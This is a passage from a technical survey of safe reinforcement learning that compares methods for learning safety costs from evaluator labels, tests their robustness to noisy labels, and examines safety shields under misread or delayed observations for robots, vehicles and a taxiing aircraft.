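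The proof does not cover mistakes by the evaluator, but the formula shows which ones would change the learned cost. If the evaluator overlooks 5 of 40 falls, p for falling is only 0.125 and the learned cost is still 1. But if it overlooks more than half of one kind of fall, perhaps because those falls happen out of view, the learned cost for that kind becomes 0.

False alarms are also harder to correct than misses. After a miss, the agent enters the unsafe state and the label gets corrected. But an agent that avoids a harmless state never collects the experience that would show it is safe, as with a shield's false alarms. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop contributed to agents becoming too cautious in tests with a small store of past labels.

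### Which episodes to label

RLSF selects episodes for labelling by how many novel states they contain. It converts each state into a short binary code, which similar states usually share, and counts how often each code has appeared in labelled episodes. A state is novel if its code has a count of zero, and the evaluator sees every episode with at least a set number of novel states. Label requests become less frequent as the agent settles into familiar behaviour, without a planned schedule.

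In one comparison, this rule led to about 1,950 label requests, and the resulting agents did better than agents whose 2,000 labelled episodes were chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. The classifier was also less accurate on novel episodes, which supports the idea that labels are most useful there. A drawback is that nobody labels further episodes once the agent's surroundings are familiar, so if an early label for a familiar state is wrong, there may be too few correct labels to outweigh it.

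### How well RLSF worked

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven standard tasks and three driving scenarios, using a program that supplied perfect labels. Seven of the standard tasks used a single label per episode. On Walker2d, where a two-legged robot must stay below a speed limit, RLSF earned 94% as much reward as the best run of an agent that knew the true cost, and it broke the speed limit in 0.05% of steps. On Car Circle, where a car must drive in circles without crossing two boundaries, it earned 65% as much reward as the best such run and crossed the boundaries in 0.54% of steps. The agents needed about 650 to 4,200 labelled episodes, depending on the task.

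The other seven tasks required a label for every step. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that one label for a long episode gives little information about which step was at fault. In the driving scenarios, the untrained car was so unsafe that the evaluator would have rejected every long segment, as in the counterexample from Sabato and Tishby. For Point Goal, the program labelled about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps, which is more than any person could label.

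In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) tested RLSF on a Goal task with coarser labels. With a cost limit of 20, the agent's learned cost was 89.5, while its true cost was 8.2. The agent sacrificed reward to reduce a cost that mostly did not exist, and earned 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent that knew the true cost. Li and colleagues attribute this to false alarms caused by long segments.

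Their own method, PbCRL, also learns from comparisons between pairs of episodes and pushes the estimated cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit. Its agent earned a reward of 23.4 at a true cost of 18.5. An agent trained with a more conventional comparison-based cost model earned 24.3 but broke the limit with a true cost of 27.0. The three cost models classified episodes with similar accuracy: 83% for RLSF, 87% for PbCRL and 85% for the conventional model. Accuracy on whole episodes is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it trains on the learned costs.

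### Splitting the verdict into factors

TraCeS, the method from Low and colleagues, uses the product that RLSF abandoned. Unlike RLSF, it doesn't need to know the cost limit. It learns from labels that only indicate whether the episode so far has been acceptable. In the experiments, an episode became unacceptable when its total cost passed 25, but the agent never saw the costs or the limit.

For an episode observed up to step t, TraCeS estimates the probability that no violation has happened yet. It writes this as a product of one factor per step:

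P(no violation up to step t) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₜ, with each f between 0 and 1

A factor near 1 means the step added little risk, and a low factor means the probability dropped sharply at that step. A step with factor f has a cost of −ln f, which is 0 when f = 1 and grows as f falls. The following example uses invented factors for a delivery robot.

| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
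|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Waits for a door | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 2. Enters the hall | 0.95 | 0.941 | 0.051 |
| 3. Cuts in front of a person | 0.20 | 0.188 | 1.609 |
| 4. Drives on | 0.98 | 0.184 | 0.020 |

The costs add up to about 1.69, almost all of it from step 3. If the evaluator rejected this episode, training changes the factors only slightly, because the prediction of 0.184 was already fairly good. If the evaluator accepted it, training raises the factors, especially the one for step 3.

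The network learns which factors should be low by comparing episodes, since a single rejected episode does not reveal this. Waiting for a door also happens in many accepted episodes, where a low factor would make the prediction worse, so its factor stays close to 1. Cutting in front of people happens mostly in rejected episodes, so its factor becomes low. The network also keeps a running summary of the episode, because the effect of a step can depend on what came before. For example, if the limit on total cost is 25, one more unit changes the label when the total is already 25 but not when it is 3.

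To keep the product from shrinking toward zero, TraCeS adds logarithms and keeps each one at or above −7. On simulated robots, the learned costs usually peaked near the step where the true total cost passed 25, and steps with no true cost received below-average learned costs.

### Violations that cannot be undone

Since no factor can exceed 1, the probability of no violation cannot rise during an episode. Low and colleagues state this as an assumption: once an episode has become unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again. The assumption holds for a running total of costs, which never shrinks, and for a brief harm such as bumping into someone, because the collision has still happened after the robot drives away.

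TraCeS fails for rules that let the agent make up for earlier behaviour, because it cannot raise the probability that an episode is safe after lowering it. For example, a delivery van that must average below 30 km/h over a trip can exceed that average in the first half and still comply by the end.

The assumption also makes labels more informative. If an episode is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation was completed between steps 21 and 40. Most of the experiments used such checkpoints instead of a single label for the whole episode. The evaluator, again a program, labelled the episode so far every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 5 steps in the shorter ones. A full episode therefore had 50 labels in Ant and 40 in CarRun, and "1,000 labelled episodes" can mean up to 50,000 labels. A person could find the right 20-step interval in a 1,000-step episode in about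 six answers, using the halving questions that Xie and colleagues used.

### From factors to a limit

An engineer using TraCeS chooses what share of episodes should be acceptable (90% in the main experiments). The agent then trains with a Lagrange multiplier to keep its average learned cost per episode at or below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

This is stricter than requiring an average probability of 0.9. Suppose the network gives nine episodes a probability of 0.999 and a tenth episode 0.01. The average is just above 0.9, so the policy meets that target. But the tenth episode has a cost of 4.6, which brings the average cost to 0.46, more than four times the limit. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The difference, called the Jensen gap, is zero when all episodes have the same probability and tends to grow as the probabilities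 spread out.

A limit on the share of unacceptable episodes doesn't restrict how bad those episodes are. An episode with a total cost of 26 gets the same final label as one with a total cost of 1,000. If one episode in ten had a cost of 1,000 and the rest had a cost of zero, 90% would be acceptable, but the average cost would be 100.

With clean labels, TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks. A simpler method that estimated a cost for each step and a limit for the total exceeded 25 on seven of them. TraCeS often gave up some reward to keep costs low. On HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, it earned a reward of 2,373, while an agent that knew the true costs earned 3,008.

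Low and colleagues also ran RLSF on eight of the tasks. It was very cautious on some, with an average cost of 1.6 on PointCircle1, but its average cost reached 33.8 on CarCircle1. The guarantee from Chirra and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires the evaluator to reject any segment with an unsafe step. In these tests an accepted segment could contain up to 25 unsafe steps, so copying a segment's label to each of its steps could mark unsafe steps as safe, as well as safe steps as unsafe.

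### The experiment with randomly flipped labels

To test how labelling mistakes affect TraCeS, Low and colleagues flipped each checkpoint label with a probability of 0, 5, 10 or 20%, both in the data used to pretrain the network and in the labels collected during training. Each agent received 1,000 labelled episodes during training. The table gives averages, with standard deviations across eight training runs in brackets. The hidden limit on cost was 25.

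| Measure | Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | None | 16.3 (4.7) | 18.0 (4.7) | 23.0 (4.0) | 21.4 (4.8) |
| Cost | 5% | 15.9 (7.8) | 33.9 (20.6) | 21.0 (4.0) | 17.8 (3.1) |
| Cost | 10% | 24.4 (14.1) | 27.3 (29.2) | 18.8 (8.4) | 11.7 (6.7) |
| Cost | 20% | 17.2 (18.9) | 49.0 (55.2) | 25.8 (15.0) | 27.4 (35.7) |
| Reward | None | 2,522 (150) | 1,426 (123) | 494 (63) | 566 (6) |
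| Reward | 5% | 2,607 (218) | 1,344 (90) | 469 (43) | 544 (40) |
| Reward | 10% | 2,293 (434) | 1,373 (119) | 364 (105) | 532 (46) |
| Reward | 20% | 2,346 (375) | 1,310 (155) | 310 (90) | 457 (149) |

Low and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to moderate noise. They report that at flip rates up to 10%, cost stays near or below the limit in all four tasks and reward declines only slightly. At 20%, they describe a modest rise in cost on some tasks.

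That description fits Ant and mostly fits CarRun, but it is too favorable for Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. Hopper's average cost was 36% above the cost limit at a 5% flip rate and nearly double the limit at 20%. AntRun, in which a four-legged robot runs between two boundaries, kept its cost near the limit but lost 26% of its reward at a 10% flip rate and 37% at 20%. At the highest flip rate, three of the four tasks exceeded the cost limit on average, AntRun and CarRun only narrowly.

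The averages for Hopper are uncertain. With eight runs and a standard deviation of 55.2, the average of 49.0 has a standard error of about 20, so the fall from 33.9 to 27.3 and the rise to 49.0 could both be due to chance. The increase from 18.0 to 33.9 is somewhat better supported, at about twice its standard error.

Flipping labels changed the spread of costs more clearly than the averages. With 20% of labels flipped, the standard deviation of cost was about four times its clean-label value on Ant and AntRun, seven times on CarRun and twelve times on Hopper. On Ant, Hopper and CarRun, it exceeded the average cost. Since cost cannot be negative, a few runs must have had much higher costs than the others. This matters to an engineer who trains one robot, because the average over eight runs may not show that one of them failed.

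### Why noise can make the agent cautious

Low and colleagues attribute the loss of reward to the Jensen gap. They argue that noisy labels make the estimated probabilities more variable, which widens the gap and makes the constraint stricter than intended. The agent then gives up reward to satisfy the constraint.

Arithmetic suggests another reason, which their paper does not discuss. Suppose a policy never violates the true rule, and the network learns to match the flipped labels exactly. At a flip rate of 5%, 95% of this policy's labels indicate no violation, so its estimated probability of no violation is 0.95 and its average cost is 0.051, about half the limit of 0.105. At 10%, the cost equals the limit. At 20%, the probability is 0.8 and the cost is 0.223, so even a perfectly safe policy breaks the limit, and the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. False alarms cause the same problem under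 an ordinary cost limit.

The two explanations predict different estimates. A network that matched labels with 20% flips would give probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 instead of between 0 and 1, so its estimates would vary less. The noise experiment measured only reward and cost, so it can't show which explanation is right. If the arithmetic is the main cause, lowering the target would help, because with 20% flips, a policy whose episodes are acceptable 90% of the time would have an average estimate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

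Both explanations fit the lower rewards on AntRun and CarRun, and the lower costs there at 5% and 10%. Neither explains the result on Hopper, where cost rose while reward barely changed. Jensen's inequality compares estimated probabilities with one another, so it doesn't protect against estimates that are all too high. Flipped labels can inflate the estimates by marking violations as acceptable.

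TraCeS labels the episodes whose estimated cost is most uncertain relative to its average. When the researchers instead chose 1,000 episodes at random, with clean labels, Hopper's cost rose from 18.0 to 31.1, while most other tasks stayed within the limit. They explain that early episodes on Hopper can contain large, concentrated violations, so it matters which ones the network learns from. Noise may have made the choice of episodes worse as well as corrupting the labels, though nobody has tested this.

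Li and colleagues ran a related test on their own method but measured the cost model instead of the agent's behaviour. They compared learned costs with true ones using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. On the Goal task, this distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5, 36.8 and 82.8 with 5%, 10% and 30% of labels wrong. On a driving task with clear lanes and distances, it rose only from 5.9 to 9.4. Such a measure is not enough, because agents trained on noisy labels may become either reckless or timid, as the Hopper and AntRun results show.

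### Fewer checkpoints and a human evaluator

Checkpoints take a lot of resources, so Low and colleagues also tested using fewer of them. They kept the number of labelled episodes at 1,000 and the labels clean. The table shows the average cost, again with a limit of 25.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 |
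| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

With a fifth of the labels, the Ant agent did well and earned more reward, but the Walker2d agent exceeded the limit and lost about 17% of its reward. Low and colleagues suggest that a fast walker operates close to the speed limit, where small errors about which steps were at fault change the policy noticeably.

With 5,000 episodes, each labelled only once at the end, the average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation was 51.6. One label per episode can therefore be enough, but it is much less reliable than labels at several points in the episode.

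A program produced all of these labels. In a small study with a human annotator, the HalfCheetah robot had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator marked whether it fell in each episode. The robot received no other reward. Each method had 100 labelled episodes per training run. The annotator then judged ten new episodes from each of three runs per method, without knowing which method had produced them. The robot avoided falling in 66.7% of episodes with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF and 33.3% with the simpler method.

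These percentages correspond to 20, 15 and 10 episodes out of 30, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The robot still fell in a third of episodes under the best method. The study did not measure how often the annotator made mistakes, though there may have been very few because a fall is easy to see.

### Errors that random flipping leaves out

Random flips are relatively easy to average out. In the noise experiment, a full episode had 40 or 50 labels, and the researchers flipped each one separately. At a flip rate of 10%, about 45 labels in a 50-label episode stayed correct. Some flips also produced sequences that the method assumes are impossible, such as a violation at step 40 followed by no violation at step 60. A network that can only lower its estimate over time cannot reproduce that sequence, so its estimates fall somewhere between the conflicting labels. When an evaluator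 gives only one verdict per episode, the episode has no other labels to offset a wrong one, and the experiment did not test wrong verdicts on whole episodes.

It also did not test errors that recur in the same situation, such as those from the camera that cannot see below the workbench. More labels from that camera would only strengthen the network's prediction that the hidden contacts are harmless. In RLSF, the same blind spot would bring p for those contacts close to 1 if nothing else went wrong in the episode.

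People also make systematic errors. An evaluator may be lenient with borderline episodes, or become stricter after seeing an accident. Low and colleagues acknowledge that a drifting standard could require further adjustments to their method. Evaluators are also likely to label some violations late. Suppose a robot hits someone at step 30 and the evaluator notices only after step 60. The labels at steps 40 and 60 would indicate no violation, and the first label to indicate one would be at step 80. The network would then attribute the violation to steps 61 to 80, when the robot may already have stopped to let the person get up.

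## Shields that misread the state or see it late

The evaluators and classifiers in the last few sections learn which states are unsafe from labelled experience. A shield doesn't need labelled experience because engineers compute it in advance from a model of the environment, so it can rule out a doomed state before any agent has failed there. But in use, the shield has to identify the current state to determine which actions are safe. It applies the wrong rule if the camera misreads the scene or the reading is out of date.

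### Computing a shield

Engineers start with a simplified model of the environment and a list of unsafe states. For a delivery robot near a staircase, the model might include the robot's position and speed but leave out what it is carrying. Instead of listing states, engineers can write rules about sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

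The next step treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. In each round the environment makes a move, such as a person stepping into the corridor, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. To solve the game, a program first marks all the unsafe states. It then marks the doomed states, where the environment has a move that leaves the agent no sure way to avoid the states already marked, and repeats this until there are no more to add. In the unmarked states, the shield permits every action that cannot lead to a marked state.

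This approach prepares for the worst possible behaviour, which can be too strict when accidents are merely unlikely. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe can use probabilities instead. It calculates the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where the sum covers all possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the probability of failure from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose the delivery robot drives past the stairs on a wet floor. It has a 90% chance of reaching a state where m is 0.01, and a 10% chance of slipping to the edge, where m is 0.2. The risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits the action, but one with a threshold of 0.01 blocks it.

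Some shields give the agent a list of safe actions, which the learning algorithm must be able to handle. Shields that replace unsafe actions work with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that they can bias learning, because the agent chooses one action and sees the result of another. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that replacement can also reduce performance, because such shields usually wait until the agent is about to act unsafely and then force a safe action that may be a poor one for the task.

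Pranger and Könighofer compared agents with and without shields in two grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid. An agent whose shield allowed no risk soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught.

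The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, the list of unsafe states and the reading of the current state. If the model treats a wet floor as dry, the calculated risks will be too low. If the list leaves out a glass door, the shield will let the robot drive through it. The reading comes from software that converts each observation into a state in the model. If the software places the robot a metre further from the stairs than it is, the shield will permit actions that are safe only with that extra metre.

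The two grid worlds avoid most of these problems because the software generates the model directly from the environment. In other environments, someone has to write the model, which can take considerable expertise. The tool also stores every state separately, so it only works for small models.

Another option is to learn the model from the agent's experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield with new data during training. This forces a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the agent can correct a false alarm only by trying an action the current shield forbids.

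### Switching the shield off

A shielded agent never experiences the accidents that the shield prevents, so it may not learn to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training agents on six grid-world tasks for 5,000 episodes. Some agents lost their shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or gradually, as the probability of applying it fell to zero. The table shows the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

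| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was removed abruptly had all their violations in the remaining 4,000 episodes, a rate of about 47%. Agents that never had a shield had a rate of 63%, so the shielded agents had learned only limited caution in their first 1,000 episodes. The shield had removed dangerous actions from the agent's choices, so the agent never received a penalty for them and had no reason to stop preferring them.

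As the shield was gradually removed, it still blocked most forbidden actions, but the agent occasionally carried one out and received the penalty. The continued blocking partly explains the low number of violations during training. The five violations after training are better evidence that the agent had learned to manage without the shield. It may not keep avoiding violations if it continues to learn, since the Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues trained with penalties kept returning to the forbidden zone.

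More recently, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same safety filter on in training and deployment, which it describes as critical to its method. Because the policy is trained on the consequences of each override, it learns tactics that rarely trigger the filter. The policy may also come to depend on the filter, so switching to a stricter or looser filter afterward could lead to situations that did not arise in training.

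### Acting on a set of possible states

Carr and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent can't see the full state. In one, a rover receives only noisy information about its position and battery level. Their shield tracks every state the rover could be in, given its past actions and observations. It permits an action only if the rover could still stay safe afterwards, whichever of those states is the true one.

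The shield needs a model of which events are possible, but not how likely they are. If the goal is only to avoid unsafe states, the model can safely include events that never happen, although this makes the shield more cautious. If the model leaves out an event that does happen, the safety guarantee no longer holds. In experiments, agents given the set of possible states without a shield learned faster but still had accidents.

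This method works poorly when a neural network reads the state from camera images. The network may occasionally mistake almost any state for almost any other, so the set of possible states grows until hardly any action is safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to keep the set small. It runs the network on images whose true states are known, and calculates how many candidate states each set must include to contain the true one in, say, 99% of cases. The set may contain one state for a clear image and several for a blurred one.

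The researchers then compute an ordinary shield, as if the agent could see perfectly. An action passes only if this shield permits it in every state in the set. For example, if an aircraft on a taxiway could be in any of three states, the shield must permit the action in all three.

| State | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Near the left edge | Right |
| On the centreline | Left, straight, right |
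| Near the right edge | Left |

If the set contains "near the left edge" and "on the centreline", the aircraft may only steer right. That is safe, but if the aircraft is actually on the centreline, the shield has blocked two harmless actions. If the set contains all three states, no action is permitted in all of them, so the aircraft is stuck. The dangerous case is when the aircraft is near the left edge but the set contains only "on the centreline", because the shield then permits it to steer left, off the taxiway.

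### How small risks add up

Even with perfect vision, a shield that permits small risks can allow a large one over time. Let λ now stand for the highest risk the shield permits for one action. Scarbro and colleagues proved that the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Under this bound, the probability of staying safe can fall by a fraction λ at each step. With λ = 0.001, the bound on the probability of a safety violation is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 steps, λ would have to be about 0.00001.

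A shield that looks further ahead when it calculates risk has the same bound. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but at the next step the agent may again choose any action with a risk of up to λ. In the paper's example, the agent reaches the bound exactly by repeating an action that fails with probability λ. Most agents would do better because they don't take the maximum risk at every step.

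The proof assumes perfect perception, a starting state with at least one permitted action, and an agent that never gets stuck. Some earlier shields kept the agent from getting stuck by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one action always passed. But they can't guarantee overall safety, because even the safest action may be very likely to fail. Pranger and Könighofer's tool uses a fixed threshold but permits the least risky actions when none meets it. This keeps the agent moving, but the threshold no longer limits the risk in those states.

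### Results for a taxiing aircraft

Scarbro and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and set aside 15% for calibration. A neural network sorted each image into one of 15 states, which combined five positions relative to the centreline with three headings. The aircraft could steer left, steer right or go straight, and the chosen action took effect 90% of the time. The researchers entered the network's error rates into a mathematical model of the task and calculated the probability of each outcome.

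Raising the required coverage (the share of sets that should contain the true state) from 95% to 99.5% made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. At 95%, the aircraft completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield that relied on the network's best guess. At the higher settings, it completed fewer runs.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) later tested the conformal shield on the same perception data in 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. With 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs left the taxiway, 85.5% got stuck and only 2% finished. With 95% coverage, no runs got stuck, but 75% left the taxiway and 25% finished. The stricter shield prevented failures mainly by stopping the aircraft.

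Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the vehicle can stop safely. An aircraft on the ground can stop and hand control to a pilot, but a car on a motorway may not be able to.

The 95% coverage applies to each reading separately, which helps explain the high failure rate. If errors were independent, only 36% of 20-step runs would have the true state in every set, compared with about 90% at 99.5% coverage. These percentages explain only part of the result, because not every misreading causes a failure and the aircraft could also leave the taxiway because its chosen action didn't take effect.

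### When calibration data stop matching

The coverage guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the later images come from the same mix of situations. For the taxiing test, the researchers photographed the taxiway from random positions. An aircraft controlled by a policy and a shield will visit a different mix.

Suppose the set contains the true state in 99% of images from the middle of the taxiway but only 80% of images from near the edge. If 5% of the calibration images come from near the edge, the measured coverage is about 98%. If the policy later spends half its time near the edge, perhaps because cutting corners is faster, coverage falls to about 90%. The coverage guarantee no longer applies, even though the network hasn't changed.

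Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest collecting new images while the shield is running, recalibrating on them and repeating the process, but they leave this for future work. Each recalibration changes the shield, which may change the aircraft's behaviour again, so the process might never settle.

Learned shields can also misjudge the state. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a shield for a simulated one-legged robot switched to a backup policy whenever the predicted probability of success fell below 99%. The measured success rate was still below 99%. The paper attributes the gap to the main policy, which was trained for speed and reached states unlike those in the shield's training data.

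Scarbro and Mangal try to address this by measuring the network's errors separately for each true state. For example, they estimate how often it outputs "on the centreline" when the aircraft is near the left edge. Under a new policy, the aircraft may spend more time near the edge, but the network would read an image taken there the same way. The 99% and 80% figures in the example above would both remain correct.

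Each error rate is estimated from a limited number of images, so the method uses a range instead of a single number. If the network never makes a particular error in 100 images of a state, a 95% confidence interval still allows an error rate of up to 3.6%. A model with hidden states is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and one with such ranges is an interval POMDP.

The shield combines these ranges with the history of actions and readings. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states and an action that is safe only in state 1. The shield starts with a probability of between 40% and 60% that the system is in state 1. It then receives a reading that occurs 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 consistent with these ranges is

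(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

The highest value is about 0.87. The shield uses the lowest value, so it blocks the action if it requires a probability of at least 0.6.

### How well the interval method works

The next table compares the methods on the same taxiing data. The "single estimate" shield also uses the history but treats the measured error rates as exact.

| Shield | Left the taxiway | Got stuck | Finished |
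|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single estimate | 47% | 15% | 38% |

None of these shields would be good enough for a real aircraft. The interval shield is a compromise between the two conformal settings, but the stricter conformal shield had the fewest failures. The simpler single-estimate shield finished the most runs, but almost half of its runs failed.

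The comparison also doesn't test the objection that led to the interval method. Scarbro and Mangal assumed that the calibration data matched the images in use, so the results show how the shields perform when the conformal guarantee should hold. A fairer test would calibrate both shields under one policy and run them under another. Even the interval method could fail if rain or a dirty lens changed how the network reads a given state, because its ranges reflect only the conditions in which the images were collected.

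In the main taxiing test, which used error data from a different perception system, the interval shield failed less often than the single-estimate shield (25.5% of runs versus 36%), but it got stuck more often (21.5% versus 1%) and finished fewer runs (53% versus 63%). The version that considers every possible state, as Carr and colleagues do, got stuck in 91% of runs because no action was safe in all of those states.

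The interval method's formal guarantee is much weaker than its measured performance. If the method allows only actions that the perfect-vision shield would permit with at least 95% probability, the proof guarantees that at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of 20-step runs will avoid failure. In the experiment, 66% did. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges.

Results on other tasks depended on how much each reading revealed about the state. In a grid with 50 states but only three possible readings, the interval shield failed in 5.5% of runs and got stuck in 80.5%. In a pole-balancing task, where readings nearly identified the state, all the shields the researchers could run failed in at most 3% of runs and never got stuck. The interval shield was too slow for this task and for the largest one, which had 344 states. On the taxiing task, it took about 83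 milliseconds per decision, while the single-estimate shield took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

In all of these tests, the controller had learned the task without a shield, and the shield replaced rejected actions with random permitted ones. A controller trained with the shield might learn to avoid situations that produce ambiguous readings, and so get stuck less often. These tests do not show how large that effect would be.

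### Observations that arrive late

Even an accurate sensor's readings are slightly out of date when they reach the shield, because collecting, processing and sending data takes time. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the shield to keep the system safe from every state it could have reached since the last observation. The paper assumes a maximum delay, which is simpler than the varying reaction times of human supervisors.

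Their driving model uses half-second steps, in each of which a car can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared or hold its speed. At 10 metres per second, a car needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. If its information about an obstacle is 1.5 seconds old, the car may have travelled 15 metres since then, so the shield has to allow 40 metres.

Other road users add more uncertainty. The shield can account for the commands it has already sent to its own car, but it has no information about what other drivers have done in the meantime. After 1.5 seconds, a car last seen at 10 metres per second will have moved between 12.75 and 17.25 metres and could be travelling at anywhere from 7 to 13 metres per second, depending on whether it braked or accelerated. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of these cases.

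Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on a more reckless version of its standard automated driver. At an intersection without traffic lights, a shield with no delay braked continuously until the danger had passed. Shields designed for longer delays braked earlier and intervened for longer. They also switched on and off several times, because they guarded against the worst case until later observations showed that it hadn't happened. The car avoided a collision in every scenario tested.

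In a second test, pedestrians could move one metre in any direction in each half-second step. After a 1.5-second delay, they could be up to three metres from their last observed position, so the shield again braked earlier. The car occasionally entered states with no permitted action because the model rounded positions and speeds, but it never broke the safety rule. By design, the model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power, which probably left a margin for such errors.

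Longer delays also make a shield harder to compute. The table lists the stopping distances from the driving model and the computing times for the pedestrian test.

| Delay | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 30 m | 9 s |
| 1 s | 35 m | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 40 m | 119 s |

After the first step, each additional half second of delay made the computation take about 3.5 to 4 times as long. The intersection shield showed a similar increase, from 13 to 48 to 167 seconds. The computation has to cover every sequence of recent commands whose effects aren't yet visible, and with three possible actions per step, a three-step delay gives 27 sequences. The algorithm saves time by first discarding states that can't be controlled even with a shorter delay. The computation is done before the car drives, so it doesn't slow the car's reactions.

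A third experiment measured how much the added caution interferes with a task. A robot collected treasures in a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. With no delay, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened about 91 times. With a three-step delay, it collected 26.8, a drop of 37%, and the shield intervened 122 times. The first step of delay reduced the average by 8.2 treasures, because the robot had to keep further away from where it had last seen the child.

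The guarantee holds only if delays stay within the assumed maximum. If engineers design a shield for delays of up to 1.5 seconds and an observation arrives two seconds late, a car travelling at 10 metres per second could be five metres closer to an obstacle than the shield allows for. Assuming a longer maximum delay would cover this case, but the car would then drive more cautiously even when its sensors were fast.

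### Learning with delayed observations and costs

These experiments used programmed drivers and robots, so they don't show how a delay-resilient shield affects a learning agent. Researchers have mostly studied learning under delay as a separate problem. The standard solution is to include recent actions in the state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) defines the new state for a delay of Δ steps as

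xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁)

When observations are delayed, the agent can treat the last observed state, followed by every action since then, as its current state and use ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains that the best policy for this new problem is also the best for the original problem with delay.

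This makes the learning problem much larger. With three actions, a ten-step delay produces 59,049 possible action sequences for each observed state. When delays vary, *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) treats every delay as the maximum, which it describes as a common simplification. Like the shield, the agent then behaves as if its information were always as old as possible.

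A late safety cost is easier to handle if it arrives together with the state it belongs to, because a program can then match the cost to the right state and action. The 2026 paper assumes this for rewards. If a collision report arrives on a different schedule, for example because someone has to review the footage first, the program also needs to know when the collision happened.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) suggests that constrained methods suit delayed systems because a limit on total cost can tolerate late feedback. A violation reported late does still add to the total, but the limit itself doesn't make a car brake 15 metres earlier. The agent has to learn that margin from experience, whereas a delay-resilient shield includes it from the start if its model and maximum delay are correct.

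## Safety costs written by hand and computed in simulators

A simulator stores the exact position, speed and contacts of every object, so a program inside it does not have to deal with late or misread observations. After each step, a few lines of code compare these values with a rule and return a cost, usually 1 if the robot has broken the rule and 0 otherwise. Many of the experiments described so far took their costs or labels from such code.

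Labels that a simulator computes from hand-written rules contain almost no random error. To check whether a robot has entered a forbidden circle on the floor, for example, the code compares the robot's distance from the centre with the radius and returns the right answer every time. The rule may still be wrong, because an engineer can leave out a hazard, put a threshold in the wrong place or ignore the circumstances. A policy trained in the simulator may also be used on a physical robot, whose motors and sensors behave differently.

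### Rules and limits in two test suites

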